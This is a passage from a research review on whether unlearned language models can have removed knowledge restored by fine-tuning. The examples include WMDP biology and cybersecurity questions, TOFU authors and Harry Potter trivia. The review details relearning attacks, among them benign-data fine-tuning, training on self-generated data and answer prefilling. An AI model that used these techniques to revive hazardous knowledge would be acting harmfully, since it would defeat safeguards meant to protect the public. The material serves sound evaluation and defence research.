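This can't be a general rule, because the NPO and DPO models were also trained on questions from the biology retain set, and fine-tuning on ten more such questions still restored much of their accuracy. But it is a reason not to rely on WikiText alone when testing a safeguard. If a developer uses Wikipedia text to preserve a model's behaviour during unlearning, the safeguard is most likely to hold when the model is fine-tuned on Wikipedia.

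### School mathematics

The forum post with graded written answers from two RMU-type models also describes a test with different unrelated data. Its author fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems that contain no biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | Share of lost accuracy regained | MMLU before and after |
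|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5%, 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3%, 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6%, 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7%, 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3%, 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9%, 54.7% |

ILU is added to other unlearning methods to make their effects survive later fine-tuning. It seems to have reduced recovery without preventing it. IDK-AP, which trains the model to reply that it doesn't know, allowed the least recovery.

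WMDP-Bio accuracy rose for all six models, but the author counts only five as possible recoveries. The sixth, unlearned by gradient difference, had also been reduced to guessing on MMLU, and fine-tuning repaired its general abilities, so it is a poor test of whether unlearning had hidden biology in particular. But arithmetic problems can't have taught it biology, so the knowledge behind its higher score must already have been in the weights. An attacker wouldn't care that other abilities came back too.

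The RMU result is the clearest evidence that data from a different subject can reverse unlearning. The 92% regained matches the result with ten biology papers, but the models differ and the match is probably a coincidence. The post doesn't say how many problems were used, so it is unclear whether a handful would have been enough. It also reports results for only one unrelated dataset, GSM8K, which consists of questions with worked answers. WikiText is continuous prose, and that difference might matter as much as the subject.

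As with the edits to the models' internal signals, the scores overstate what an attacker would gain. A smaller check of written answers after the mathematics fine-tuning showed a similar pattern, though the grading was not blind. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may reflect only a change in which letter they rated most probable. But the RMU model's score rose by more than 41 points while its general ability fell slightly, and that rise is too large to dismiss.

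### Training data written by the model itself

An attacker may not need to find any text. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues brought back private facts by fine-tuning language models on data the models had written themselves. The facts were pairs of names and email addresses from the public emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Nobody had tried to remove them. The researchers had trained the models on the pairs and then on Wikipedia text from WikiText, and this second round of training made the models recall fewer addresses.

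The attacker in this experiment knows that the facts link names to email addresses but has no genuine pairs. The attacker has the model propose an address for each name on a list, keeps the 50 proposals that the model rates most probable, and trains the model on those. In six small models, one round increased the number of correct addresses, out of 100 tested, by 6 to 21. GPT-2 Medium gained the most, going from 42 to 63. Training on 50 genuine pairs would have recovered only about three more.

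Some of the proposals could have been correct and given the model the answers. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the attack with names that appeared neither in the memorized pairs nor in the test. None of the 1,500 proposals matched a test address, and GPT-2 Medium still rose to 57.3 on average. They also applied the same changes to the weights of a comparison model that had never seen the 100 test addresses. That model got 13 right before the changes, presumably because some addresses can be guessed from the person's name, and 13 after. The gain therefore depended on what the attacked model had learned earlier.

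The data had to resemble the task. Shuffling the questions made no difference to the average, but replacing them with a generic question that named nobody left GPT-2 Medium at 41, slightly below where it started. Recovery was also much weaker when the researchers paired names with random strings, which have no pattern to exploit. Email addresses usually follow a pattern, and training on it may help a model retrieve an address it has partly memorised, but hazardous technical knowledge may have no comparable pattern.

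Deliberate unlearning resisted the attack far better than ordinary forgetting did. After moderate NPO, the attack raised recall only from 71.0% to 71.3%, and after stronger NPO, recall stayed at 32.0%. This result covers only one kind of fact and an attacker who trains only on the model's own guesses. In the experiment by Łucki and colleagues, ten biology questions with correct answers restored two thirds of the accuracy that NPO had removed.

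## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Accuracy after fine-tuning can't by itself show whether an unlearned model has recovered knowledge or learned it afresh. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) finds that many tests have this problem because they put new information into a model while checking what it already knows. The paper recommends that tests add as little information as possible.

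Fine-tuning on ten examples, as Łucki and colleagues did, teaches a model very little new knowledge. Other researchers count how many fine-tuning steps a model needs to regain its accuracy, and treat a fast recovery as a sign that the knowledge had survived. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that speed has no baseline, because nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have taken. They instead fine-tune on data that can't reveal the tested answers, however much of it the attacker has. Siddiqui and colleagues, who study image classifiers, compare each unlearned model with one that was never trained on the removed data.

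### What it means to remove a fact

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. In a hypothetical second world, it was founded in 1949 and every document gives that year. Someone trains a model in each world and then makes both models unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the two sets of weights will differ only through the randomness of training, and a person inspecting a model's weights will not be able to tell which world it came from.

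Deeb and Roger express this condition with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if and only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) = 0.

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the weights, and *H*(*Y* | *U*(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely at first, *H*(*Y*) is one bit. The weights then carry one bit of information about the answer if they settle it, and zero bits if both years remain equally likely.

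The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Anyone who knows what the organization does can rule out the Middle Ages, but general knowledge isn't enough to choose between 1948 and 1949. The standard may also be stricter than safety requires, since hiding a fact well enough could be sufficient. A model that meets the standard may still quickly learn the fact from a text that states it.

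### Splitting the forget set

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one would have no practical way of guessing the last. They divide the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. They then fine-tune the model on T, as an attacker would, and test it on V.

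Correct answers on V must come from the weights, because T doesn't reveal them, as in Hu and colleagues' tests with fictitious authors. Training on T can still help the attacker, because the same unlearning hid both groups. If unlearning has made the model avoid giving correct dates, training it on the dates in T may lead it to give the correct dates for V as well.

Independence lets Deeb and Roger use hundreds of training facts without giving away the test answers. They built four datasets.

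| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | Why T should not reveal V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of 20th-century events, such as Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain in 1975 | Pretraining | One event's date says little about another's |
| MMLU | Exam questions | Pretraining | T and V cover different subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining | The researchers removed questions that overlap |
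| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning just before unlearning | The years are random |

Each dataset has five parts of 157 facts. Four parts form T, the 628 facts given to the attacker, and the fifth is V. For WMDP-Deduped, the researchers cut 3,260 questions to 785 by removing those that test a skill or resemble another question. They filtered so strictly that most of the removed questions would probably have been harmless to keep.

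Most of the tests used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning data stated the facts in ordinary sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact regardless of how it is presented. In the main comparison, unlearning was allowed to lower the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep by at most 5%.

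### The recovery rate

Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on V back almost to its original level in all three datasets of pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger summarize the results with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after training on T) / (original model's accuracy on V after the same training).

The original model gets the same training because practice on multiple-choice questions can raise any model's score. The rate was at least 88% for every method, so the researchers conclude that unlearning had hidden most of the information rather than removing it.

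Guessing scores about 25%, so the recovery rate doesn't start at zero. If the original model scores 60%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 25/60, or about 42%. If the original scores 40%, guessing gives about 63%. This makes recovery rates hard to compare across datasets of different difficulty.

Subtracting 25 points from both accuracies corrects for guessing. In the 60% example, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scored 52.8%. The corrected recovery rate is (52.8 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 79%, so most of the knowledge has still come back.

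The figure also slightly overstates what an attacker could recover. Deeb and Roger tried several training settings and reported the one with the highest accuracy on V, but an attacker without the answers couldn't tell which setting that was. Each result averages two runs of 157 questions, so chance could shift it by up to about 5.5 points. Neither problem is large enough to explain a near-complete recovery.

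The unlearning methods may have failed to remove knowledge because they also had to preserve the model's other knowledge. To test this, the researchers applied RMU to the Years dataset with increasing strength, until accuracy on the retained questions had fallen to 25%. Fine-tuning on T still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates, which shows that the dates remained in the weights even after unlearning strong enough to ruin the model.

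### Facts taught just before unlearning

The results for the invented birthdays were more encouraging. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25%, so very little knowledge had returned with those two methods.

This dataset also allowed a control that the other three did not. Deeb and Roger took a reference model that had never learned any of the birthdays, fine-tuned it on T and tested it on V. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing, which confirms that training on T teaches a model almost nothing about V. They couldn't run the same check for historical dates, because Llama 3's pretraining data covered those events. For the pretrained facts, the argument that T and V are independent depends on how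 the researchers chose the questions.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes recently taught facts easier to erase. Repetition may also matter, since the date of a famous event appears in many documents, and Hu and colleagues found that pairs of names were easier to recover if the model had seen them more often. One dataset isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The result also depended on whether the dataset contained duplicate names. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birth years, and the attack recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers removed them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

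Deeb and Roger tested whether the attack could recover birthdays that a model still contained, since a low recovery rate could otherwise mean only that the attack was weak. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, leaving the first half unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays but was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Fine-tuning on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays back to 83%. The attack can therefore recover hidden birthdays, which makes it more plausible that the two methods removed the birthdays in the main test rather than hiding them.

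A developer who tests unlearning only on invented facts, such as the biographies in TOFU, may therefore overestimate how safe a method is on pretrained knowledge. This bias doesn't weaken Hu and colleagues' finding, since the fictitious book titles came back even though recently taught facts may be easier to remove.

### Why chemistry questions can restore business questions

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* points out that T and V never share a subject in the MMLU test. If T contains chemistry questions and V contains business questions, for example, fine-tuning on chemistry restores the model's knowledge of business. A reader could easily conclude that any harmless data would do the same.

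That conclusion doesn't follow, because the developer had unlearned the chemistry questions too, as part of the forget set, though they have little to do with business. Training on them undid a change that affected both subjects. To test unrelated benign data, the attacker would have to train on a subject the developer hadn't unlearned, such as one of the five groups of MMLU subjects that Deeb and Roger used as the retain set. The earlier fine-tuning on school arithmetic meets this condition, since nobody had unlearned arithmetic in those models.

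### What a low score on V can mean

High accuracy on V shows that facts survived, but they may also have survived if accuracy is low. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing the facts in T would not expose those in V. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on raw text recovered more than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, at least for models unlearned in several stages. Deeb and Roger's question format may therefore miss some surviving knowledge.

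A model can also fail to recover because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports this pattern in attacks on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The versions made with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points, while versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little. A tester who looked only at the relearned score would have ranked the broken models as the most secure.

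Newer methods do better on Deeb and Roger's test without destroying the model's general ability. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the division into T and V and used filtered versions of the same questions. The table gives their biology results, with general ability measured by MMLU.

| Method | MMLU | V after unlearning | V after training on T |
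|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 64.0% | not reported |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

MLP Breaking changes the output of the layers thought to store facts. CIR and MCU both steer unlearning away from the dominant directions of the model's internal signals, which are the few directions along which the signals vary most from one text to another. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes these directions and that fine-tuning easily changes them back. In a simplified analysis, the share of a change that *n* steps of fine-tuning reverse is about

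1 − exp(−*c*σ²*n*),

where σ² is the variance of the signals along that direction and *c* is a positive constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

With these methods, the finding that at least 88% of accuracy returns no longer holds for the best available unlearning. The most resistant model in the table stays near chance accuracy and keeps almost all its general ability, so a general collapse doesn't explain its low score. But the formula describes slow recovery, which doesn't imply zero mutual information between the weights and the removed facts. Those facts may still be in the weights, and a longer or better-designed attack could recover them.

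### Image classifiers retrained without the forget set

The most direct control is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues could train one because they worked with small image classifiers. Their main model, ResNet-18, has about 11 million parameters, hundreds of times fewer than the language models in these experiments. They trained it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and then made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes.

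Siddiqui's team chose atypical aeroplanes for the 500 pictures because a model tends to get these wrong unless it trained on them. A model that has seen thousands of aeroplanes will recognize most new ones, so a retrained model gets nearly every typical picture right without having seen it. If the team had used typical pictures, no attack could have revealed a difference between forgetting and remembering.

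The retrained reference model recognized just under half of these forgotten pictures, and fine-tuning it on the retain set made almost no difference. The same fine-tuning raised several unlearned models from about that level to nearly 100%. Since it barely helped the reference model, the unlearned models' extra accuracy must have come from information that unlearning had left behind.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 atypical pictures from all ten classes, accuracy again recovered to nearly 100% for many methods, while the reference model's accuracy stayed very low. Answering "aeroplane" more often might have been enough to raise accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes, but it would not explain recovery across all ten classes.

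A common privacy test, which uses a model's predictions to infer whether a picture was in the training data, failed to detect that unlearning could be reversed. It scored 51.6% on a model unlearned with SCRUB, close to the 50% expected from chance, yet SCRUB was among the methods that fine-tuning reversed most completely.

The attacker in this experiment has the retain set, which contains the other 49,500 training images (99% of the total), including 4,500 aeroplanes. When Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on new images from the same collection instead, the model recovered somewhat less of what it had forgotten. Recovery is therefore possible without any forgotten examples, but the experiment doesn't show that a small or unrelated dataset would be enough.

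### Moving the weights further away

Siddiqui and colleagues found that the easily reversed methods had barely changed the model. They measured the distance between the original and unlearned weights (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and models further from the original generally resisted recovery better. They also averaged the original and unlearned weights in different proportions. Accuracy collapsed partway between the two for the retrained model but not for weak methods such as SCRUB, which suggests that those methods had left the weights in the same region as the original model's.

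The proposed defence deliberately moves the weights away from their original values. One version adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. Another directly rewards distance from the original weights during unlearning. With the noise method, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten aeroplanes only from 46% to 59%. However, accuracy on ordinary test images was lower, at about 90% after the attack, compared with 94% for a model that had unlearned nothing after a brief run of a milder method.

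The results were weaker on Imagenette, which has larger images. There, the noise method left the attacked model at 79%, against 64% for the retrained reference and 93% for SCRUB. Rewarding distance also stopped working on a classifier with nearly twice as many parameters when the researchers kept the same settings. They ran each experiment only once, arguing that the differences were too large for repeat runs to matter.

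### From images to language models

Developers can't usually afford this control for a large language model, so researchers use indirect measures instead, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes. Defining what the retrained model should lack is also harder, because the same fact can appear in many documents or follow from other facts. Quantization can also revive unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not do so in the image classifiers.

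Invented biographies make the comparison practical. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn some of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then fine-tuned them only on the remaining authors. Their reference model had learned only the remaining authors. They scored how much of a forgotten answer the model could complete without help, from 0 to 1.

| Model | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after |
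|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.064, 0.063 | 0.064, 0.071 |
| NPO | 0.126, 0.215 | 0.082, 0.108 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123, 0.256 | 0.195, 0.380 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086, 0.284 | 0.120, 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105, 0.412 | 0.054, 0.123 |

The reference models hardly changed while every unlearned model improved, so the central result on images carries over. But the recovery was partial, and it varied. In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, another RMU version of the smaller model rose only from 0.035 to 0.039 after fine-tuning on the retained authors. It reached 0.461 when the attacker also had the forget set.

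Chen and colleagues found a larger recovery when the removed knowledge came from pretraining. RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, and fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 42.4%. The same fine-tuning lowered the original model's accuracy from 44.6% to 43.0%, so the data don't seem to have taught new answers. This control is weaker than a reference model, because testing the original model can't reveal whether the data restated facts it already knew.

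Weight distance was a poor predictor of recovery in language models. Across 30 unlearned models, its correlation with recovery was −0.36, where −1 would mean that greater distance always went with less recovery. One reason is that a model's weights can move far without the model forgetting much. When Chen and colleagues added enough random noise to a 14-billion-parameter model to move its weights about as far as their own unlearning method did, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Averaging the original and unlearned weights in different proportions was no more informative, since 42 of the 46 models tested showed no drop in performance between the two.

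Chen and colleagues argue that it matters more which weights change. Fine-tuning adjusts a weight only if the training text activates the part of the model that feeds into it. A change to weights that respond to the forgotten text but not to the retained text should therefore survive an attack that uses only retained text. An attacker who has some of the forgotten text can activate those weights again. A measure based on this idea correlated with recovery at −0.78, even though the attacker in that comparison had both the forgotten and the retained text.

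Their own method, which deletes such weights, also slowed recovery, though the model lost some of its other knowledge. After ten passes through both sets of biographies, the model unlearned with this method scored 0.752, compared with 0.820 for NPO and 0.999 for RMU. The reference model, which had never learned the forgotten authors, reached 0.365 from the same training. Without the reference model's score, a tester would have counted everything the biographies taught as knowledge that unlearning had failed to remove.

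## Whether topic or sentence form drives recovery

The biology papers that Łucki and colleagues used to undo unlearning resembled the forget set in both topic and academic style. Either resemblance might explain the recovery, and researchers have argued for both explanations. If topic matters most, an attacker needs text from a related field, and a company that fine-tunes models for customers could block the attack by checking the topic of customers' data. If form matters most, text on any topic could work if its sentences resemble those the model unlearned.

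### Text at three distances from the subject

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) sorted fine-tuning text into three levels by how closely its subject matched the unlearned knowledge. Their benchmark, BLUR, covers Harry Potter trivia, the WMDP questions without their answer options, and RWKU, a set of questions about 200 famous people. They left TOFU out of this test because it is hard to grade how relevant a text is to an invented author.

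| Test | High relevance | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Description of the character | Wizards and magic in general | Lorem ipsum |
| WMDP | Background text from the earlier WMDP experiment | College biology | Lorem ipsum |
| RWKU | Films and celebrities | Popular car brands | Lorem ipsum |

Lorem ipsum is scrambled Latin that designers use as filler text, so it has no topic. The next table gives Rouge-L scores for the overlap between the original model's answers and those of the unlearned and fine-tuned models.

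| Test and unlearning method | Unlearned | After high | After middle | After low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, NPO | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Harry Potter, SCRUB | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, NPO | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| WMDP, SCRUB | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
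| RWKU, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| RWKU, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, SCRUB | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Fine-tuning on text closer in subject to the removed material recovered more in eight of the nine rows. In the ninth, text about car brands recovered slightly more than text about celebrities. Hu and colleagues write that fine-tuning raised the score in every case, but fine-tuning on lorem ipsum lowered it in all three RWKU rows.

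Some of the increases may not be recovered knowledge. Unlearning had damaged the WMDP models in general. One of them scattered strings of asterisks through its answer to a question about Euler's theorem in number theory. Fine-tuning on almost any text could make such a model more fluent and raise its score. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found similar damage in Llama-3.1-8B, where gradient ascent on the WMDP texts reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects by 57%, about as much as on the WMDP questions. The Harry Potter description also gives his date of birth, which one of the test questions asks for.

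### Equal training and the best step

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Sangyeon Yoon and colleagues dispute BLUR's conclusion. BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each dataset, but the datasets differed in size, so the larger ones updated the model's weights more times. One pass through 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, for example, is very little training. Recovery also rises and falls as fine-tuning continues, so a single measurement can miss the peak.

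Yoon's team repeated the experiment with gradient ascent, NPO and a variant of each. For each test, they trained on all three datasets for the same number of steps, scored the model after every step and kept the highest score. Most of the advantage of text on closer subjects disappeared. Middle-relevance text often did nearly as well as high-relevance text, and on Harry Potter even lorem ipsum recovered about as much as the other two.

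Unequal dataset size can't explain every gap that BLUR found. On WMDP, BLUR compared the high and middle datasets after the same number of training steps, so the objection there is only about when it measured them. In the example that Yoon and colleagues plot, the middle dataset overtook the high one after two steps.

Keeping the best score suits a developer who wants to know the worst case, and *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a paper on unlearning in databases of linked facts, describes it as the usual practice. But a real attacker couldn't identify the best step, and taking the highest of several noisy scores favours a dataset whose results fluctuate. The re-run shows that the three levels can reach similar peaks, but closer subjects could still give an attacker more reliable results.

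Both groups also measured overlap in wording, so a model that regains the usual phrasing of an answer but gets the fact wrong still scores well. That is a problem when the question is whether wording drives recovery. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared this kind of score with human judgments on 360 questions and found poor agreement. Yoon's next experiment avoids the problem by counting only exact names.

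### The same author or the same question

Yoon and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned about all 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could give those ten authors' full names. They compared fine-tuning on other questions about the same ten authors with fine-tuning on name questions about authors the model was supposed to keep.

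| Data | Example question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Test | What is the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on 8 September 1956? | Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti |
| Same author, different question | In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born? | Kuwait City, Kuwait |
| Different author, same question form | What is the full name of the author born in Taipei? | Hsiao Yun-Hwa |

To measure similarity of form, the researchers used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For strings *s*₁ and *s*₂ with edit distance *d*, the similarity is

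1 − *d* / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|),

where |*s*| is the number of characters in the string. Turning "book" into "back" takes two substitutions in four letters, so their similarity is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of sentences, similarity to the test set was 0.23 for the same-author data and 0.45 for the same-form data.

After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same-author data recovered no names, however long it continued. Fine-tuning on the same-form data brought names back within a few updates. In one set of results that Yoon and colleagues report in detail, it recovered two of the ten authors' names after 11 steps and eight after 23. The pattern was the same for NPO and SCRUB, and SCRUB's unlearning was completely reversible.

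A reference model gave none of the names after fine-tuning on either dataset, so the names must have survived in the unlearned model. The same-form data also worked on Phi-1.5.

The reference model's score for the same-author data is surprising, though, because those questions and answers contain Basil's full name and birthplace, so a person who had read them could answer the test question. The model evidently didn't learn to go from the birthplace to the name by training on sentences that go from the name to the birthplace. This may be part of why the same-author data failed, and if so, the failure is weak evidence about whether topic matters.

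Chen and colleagues made a related comparison on TOFU, where questions about the forgotten and retained authors have the same style. After gradient ascent, Llama-3.2-1B could complete little of the forgotten answers, scoring 0.086. Fine-tuning on the retained authors raised this to 0.284, while fine-tuning on the forgotten authors' own biographies raised it only to 0.153. This result would be expected if form mattered more than topic. But the retained set is at least nine times as large, so it may have helped more because it provided more training, the same objection Yoon's team raised against BLUR.

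Yoon and colleagues found that models trained only to refuse or to say they didn't know were even more fragile. These models recovered nearly all the names within a few steps of fine-tuning on data in the same form. This weakness may depend on the training method. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to give a fixed reply, "No idea", but they used a different loss function. Their model recovered little after fine-tuning on either unrelated topics or the retain set.

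### Why restoring the phrasing releases the name

The original answer about Basil begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", repeats his date of birth and ends with his name. Only the name is secret, and the rest is stock phrasing that recurs with small changes in the answers about other authors. As with "Anthony Mark", the probability of the whole answer is the probability of the phrasing times the probability of the name given that phrasing. Unlearning can make the whole answer improbable by lowering only the probability of the phrasing. The model then never starts the sentence, even if it would still complete it with the correct name.

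Yoon and colleagues tested this by measuring the model's prediction loss separately on the phrasing and on the name. The ratio of average phrasing loss to average name loss rose throughout unlearning, so unlearning suppressed the phrasing more than the name. They attribute this to the uniformity of the data, in which the questions share one pattern and the answers another, so training concentrates on these patterns.

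The researchers got more direct evidence by giving the unlearned model the question and the start of the answer in the stock phrasing, up to the word "is", and letting it continue. It supplied the correct name about 90% of the time, even though unlearning had stopped it from answering when given only the question. The added words gave no information beyond what was in the question. Anyone running an open-weight model can start its answers this way, so an attacker who guessed the phrasing wouldn't need to fine-tune these models.

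Same-form fine-tuning instead restores the phrasing by changing the weights. Questions about Hsiao Yun-Hwa train the model to begin its answer in the usual way, and the old association with Basil's name then completes it. This also fits the earlier gradient condition, that fine-tuning helps when its examples and the target facts push the weights in similar directions. In the unlearned models, gradients from same-form data were much closer to those from the test set than gradients from same-author data were.

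### How far the result extends beyond TOFU

TOFU's name questions are nearly identical, which favours an explanation based on form. To check that the result didn't depend on edit distance, a crude measure of grammar, Yoon and colleagues also compared part-of-speech sequences and sentence structures. All three measures rated the same-form data as closer to the test. Selecting the 190 most similar training examples by any of the three recovered 60% to 80% of the names. The measures would probably agree less on text with more varied sentences.

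On BLUR's data, edit distance explains much less. The high, middle and low datasets score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 for WMDP, and 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 for Harry Potter. Lorem ipsum scores 0.18 against English questions, so these scores are close to that of meaningless text. Yoon and colleagues argue that the datasets recovered similar amounts because their scores are close. But the TOFU data that recovered nothing scored 0.23, higher than any of BLUR's datasets. Differences of a few hundredths are weak evidence about what caused recovery.

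Yoon's team tested two cases where the model had learned the knowledge during pretraining. In one, they unlearned Harry Potter from Llama-2-7b and tested it on ten trivia questions, most of which begin "What is". Similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?", led to strong recovery. BLUR's description of Harry had little effect, even though it contained full or partial answers to five of the ten.

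The comparison isn't quite fair, because the description was continuous prose, while the trivia gave the model practice at answering questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. As in the earlier WMDP experiment, some scores exceeded the original model's, so the trivia probably did more than restore knowledge. No reference model was available to separate the effect of restored knowledge from that of practice.

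In the other case, Yoon and colleagues unlearned WMDP's biology texts from Zephyr-7B and wrote five questions about a few paragraphs from a harmless review of an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure. They built two datasets that didn't contain the answers. One contained sentences from the review with the key terms replaced by unrelated words, such as "caravans" and "stalactites". The other had the form of the test questions but equally nonsensical content.

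The altered sentences restored almost all of the lost performance, while the altered questions restored much less. Data that resembled the unlearned text therefore helped more than data that resembled the test, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning only gives the model practice with the test format. But the experiment had no dataset on the same topic in a different form, so it can't show that form matters more than topic. The altered sentences also kept the enzyme's abbreviation and phrases about where it is found in the body, so some of the topic remained.

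Other WMDP results are hard to explain by surface form. In the earlier experiment by Hu, Fu and colleagues, background text in German restored most of the accuracy that gradient ascent had removed, while gibberish restored almost none. The German text shared a subject with the English forget set but had different words and grammar. School arithmetic problems shared neither subject nor form with the biology papers, yet they restored most of what RMU had removed from Llama-3.

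These results are easier to reconcile if there are several ways to recover a capability and the unlearning method determines which ones work. When unlearning mostly suppresses a stock phrase, text containing that phrase will restore the answer. RMU disrupts the model's internal signals, so any fine-tuning that repairs them may be enough. The TOFU experiment is strong evidence that matching the sentence form can be enough when answers follow a fixed template. It doesn't show that topic is unimportant for scientific knowledge that the model learned from thousands of differently worded documents.

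### Paraphrasing the forget set

If uniform phrasing makes unlearning easy to reverse, varying the phrasing should make it harder to reverse. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each name question in several ways before unlearning. One version mentions a geology writer born in Karachi and ends with "do you happen to know their name?" The researchers discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. In their examples, the answers kept their original wording.

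After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the paraphrased set, same-form fine-tuning recovered no names. Unlearning on this set suppressed the names about as much as the phrasing. Writing the start of the answer for the model still produced 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning, but none at later stages. Llama-3-8B produced paraphrases that worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's, so the defence doesn't require an expensive model.

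Paraphrasing also did less damage, because the model forgot the names in fewer steps. An average score for knowledge of the retained authors was 0.31 with paraphrasing and 0.16 without it, while general knowledge was almost unchanged. Even with paraphrasing, the model reproduced less than half of the wording of the correct answers about the retained authors, so removal still did substantial damage to knowledge it was meant to preserve.

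Some theoretical work supports this. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) analyses how later training reverses safety training and predicts a stronger reversal when the safety training data were less varied. Its experiments are consistent with this prediction, though they concern refusals and similar behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning a fact in one form leaves it largely intact in others, which is another reason to unlearn several forms at once.

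However, the reported attacks on the paraphrased model all used the original question form. Paraphrasing had reduced the similarity between the attacker's questions and the forget set from 0.45 to 0.22, so the attack no longer matched what the model had unlearned. An attacker who knew about the defence could fine-tune on varied questions about other authors. A convincing evaluation would include that attack and reworded test questions. When Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 wordings and counted a fact as remembered if any wording produced the correct answer, measured accuracy after unlearning rose by up to 43%.

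Paraphrasing may also be harder to apply to hazardous knowledge, which developers usually unlearn using whole articles. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, found that facts are easier to unlearn if the model first learned them from several paraphrases, but that removing a single fact from a longer passage is difficult. A scientific fact that appears in many papers would be easier to unlearn because the model learned it from several wordings, but harder because each wording was part of a longer passage.

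### Screening fine-tuning data by subject

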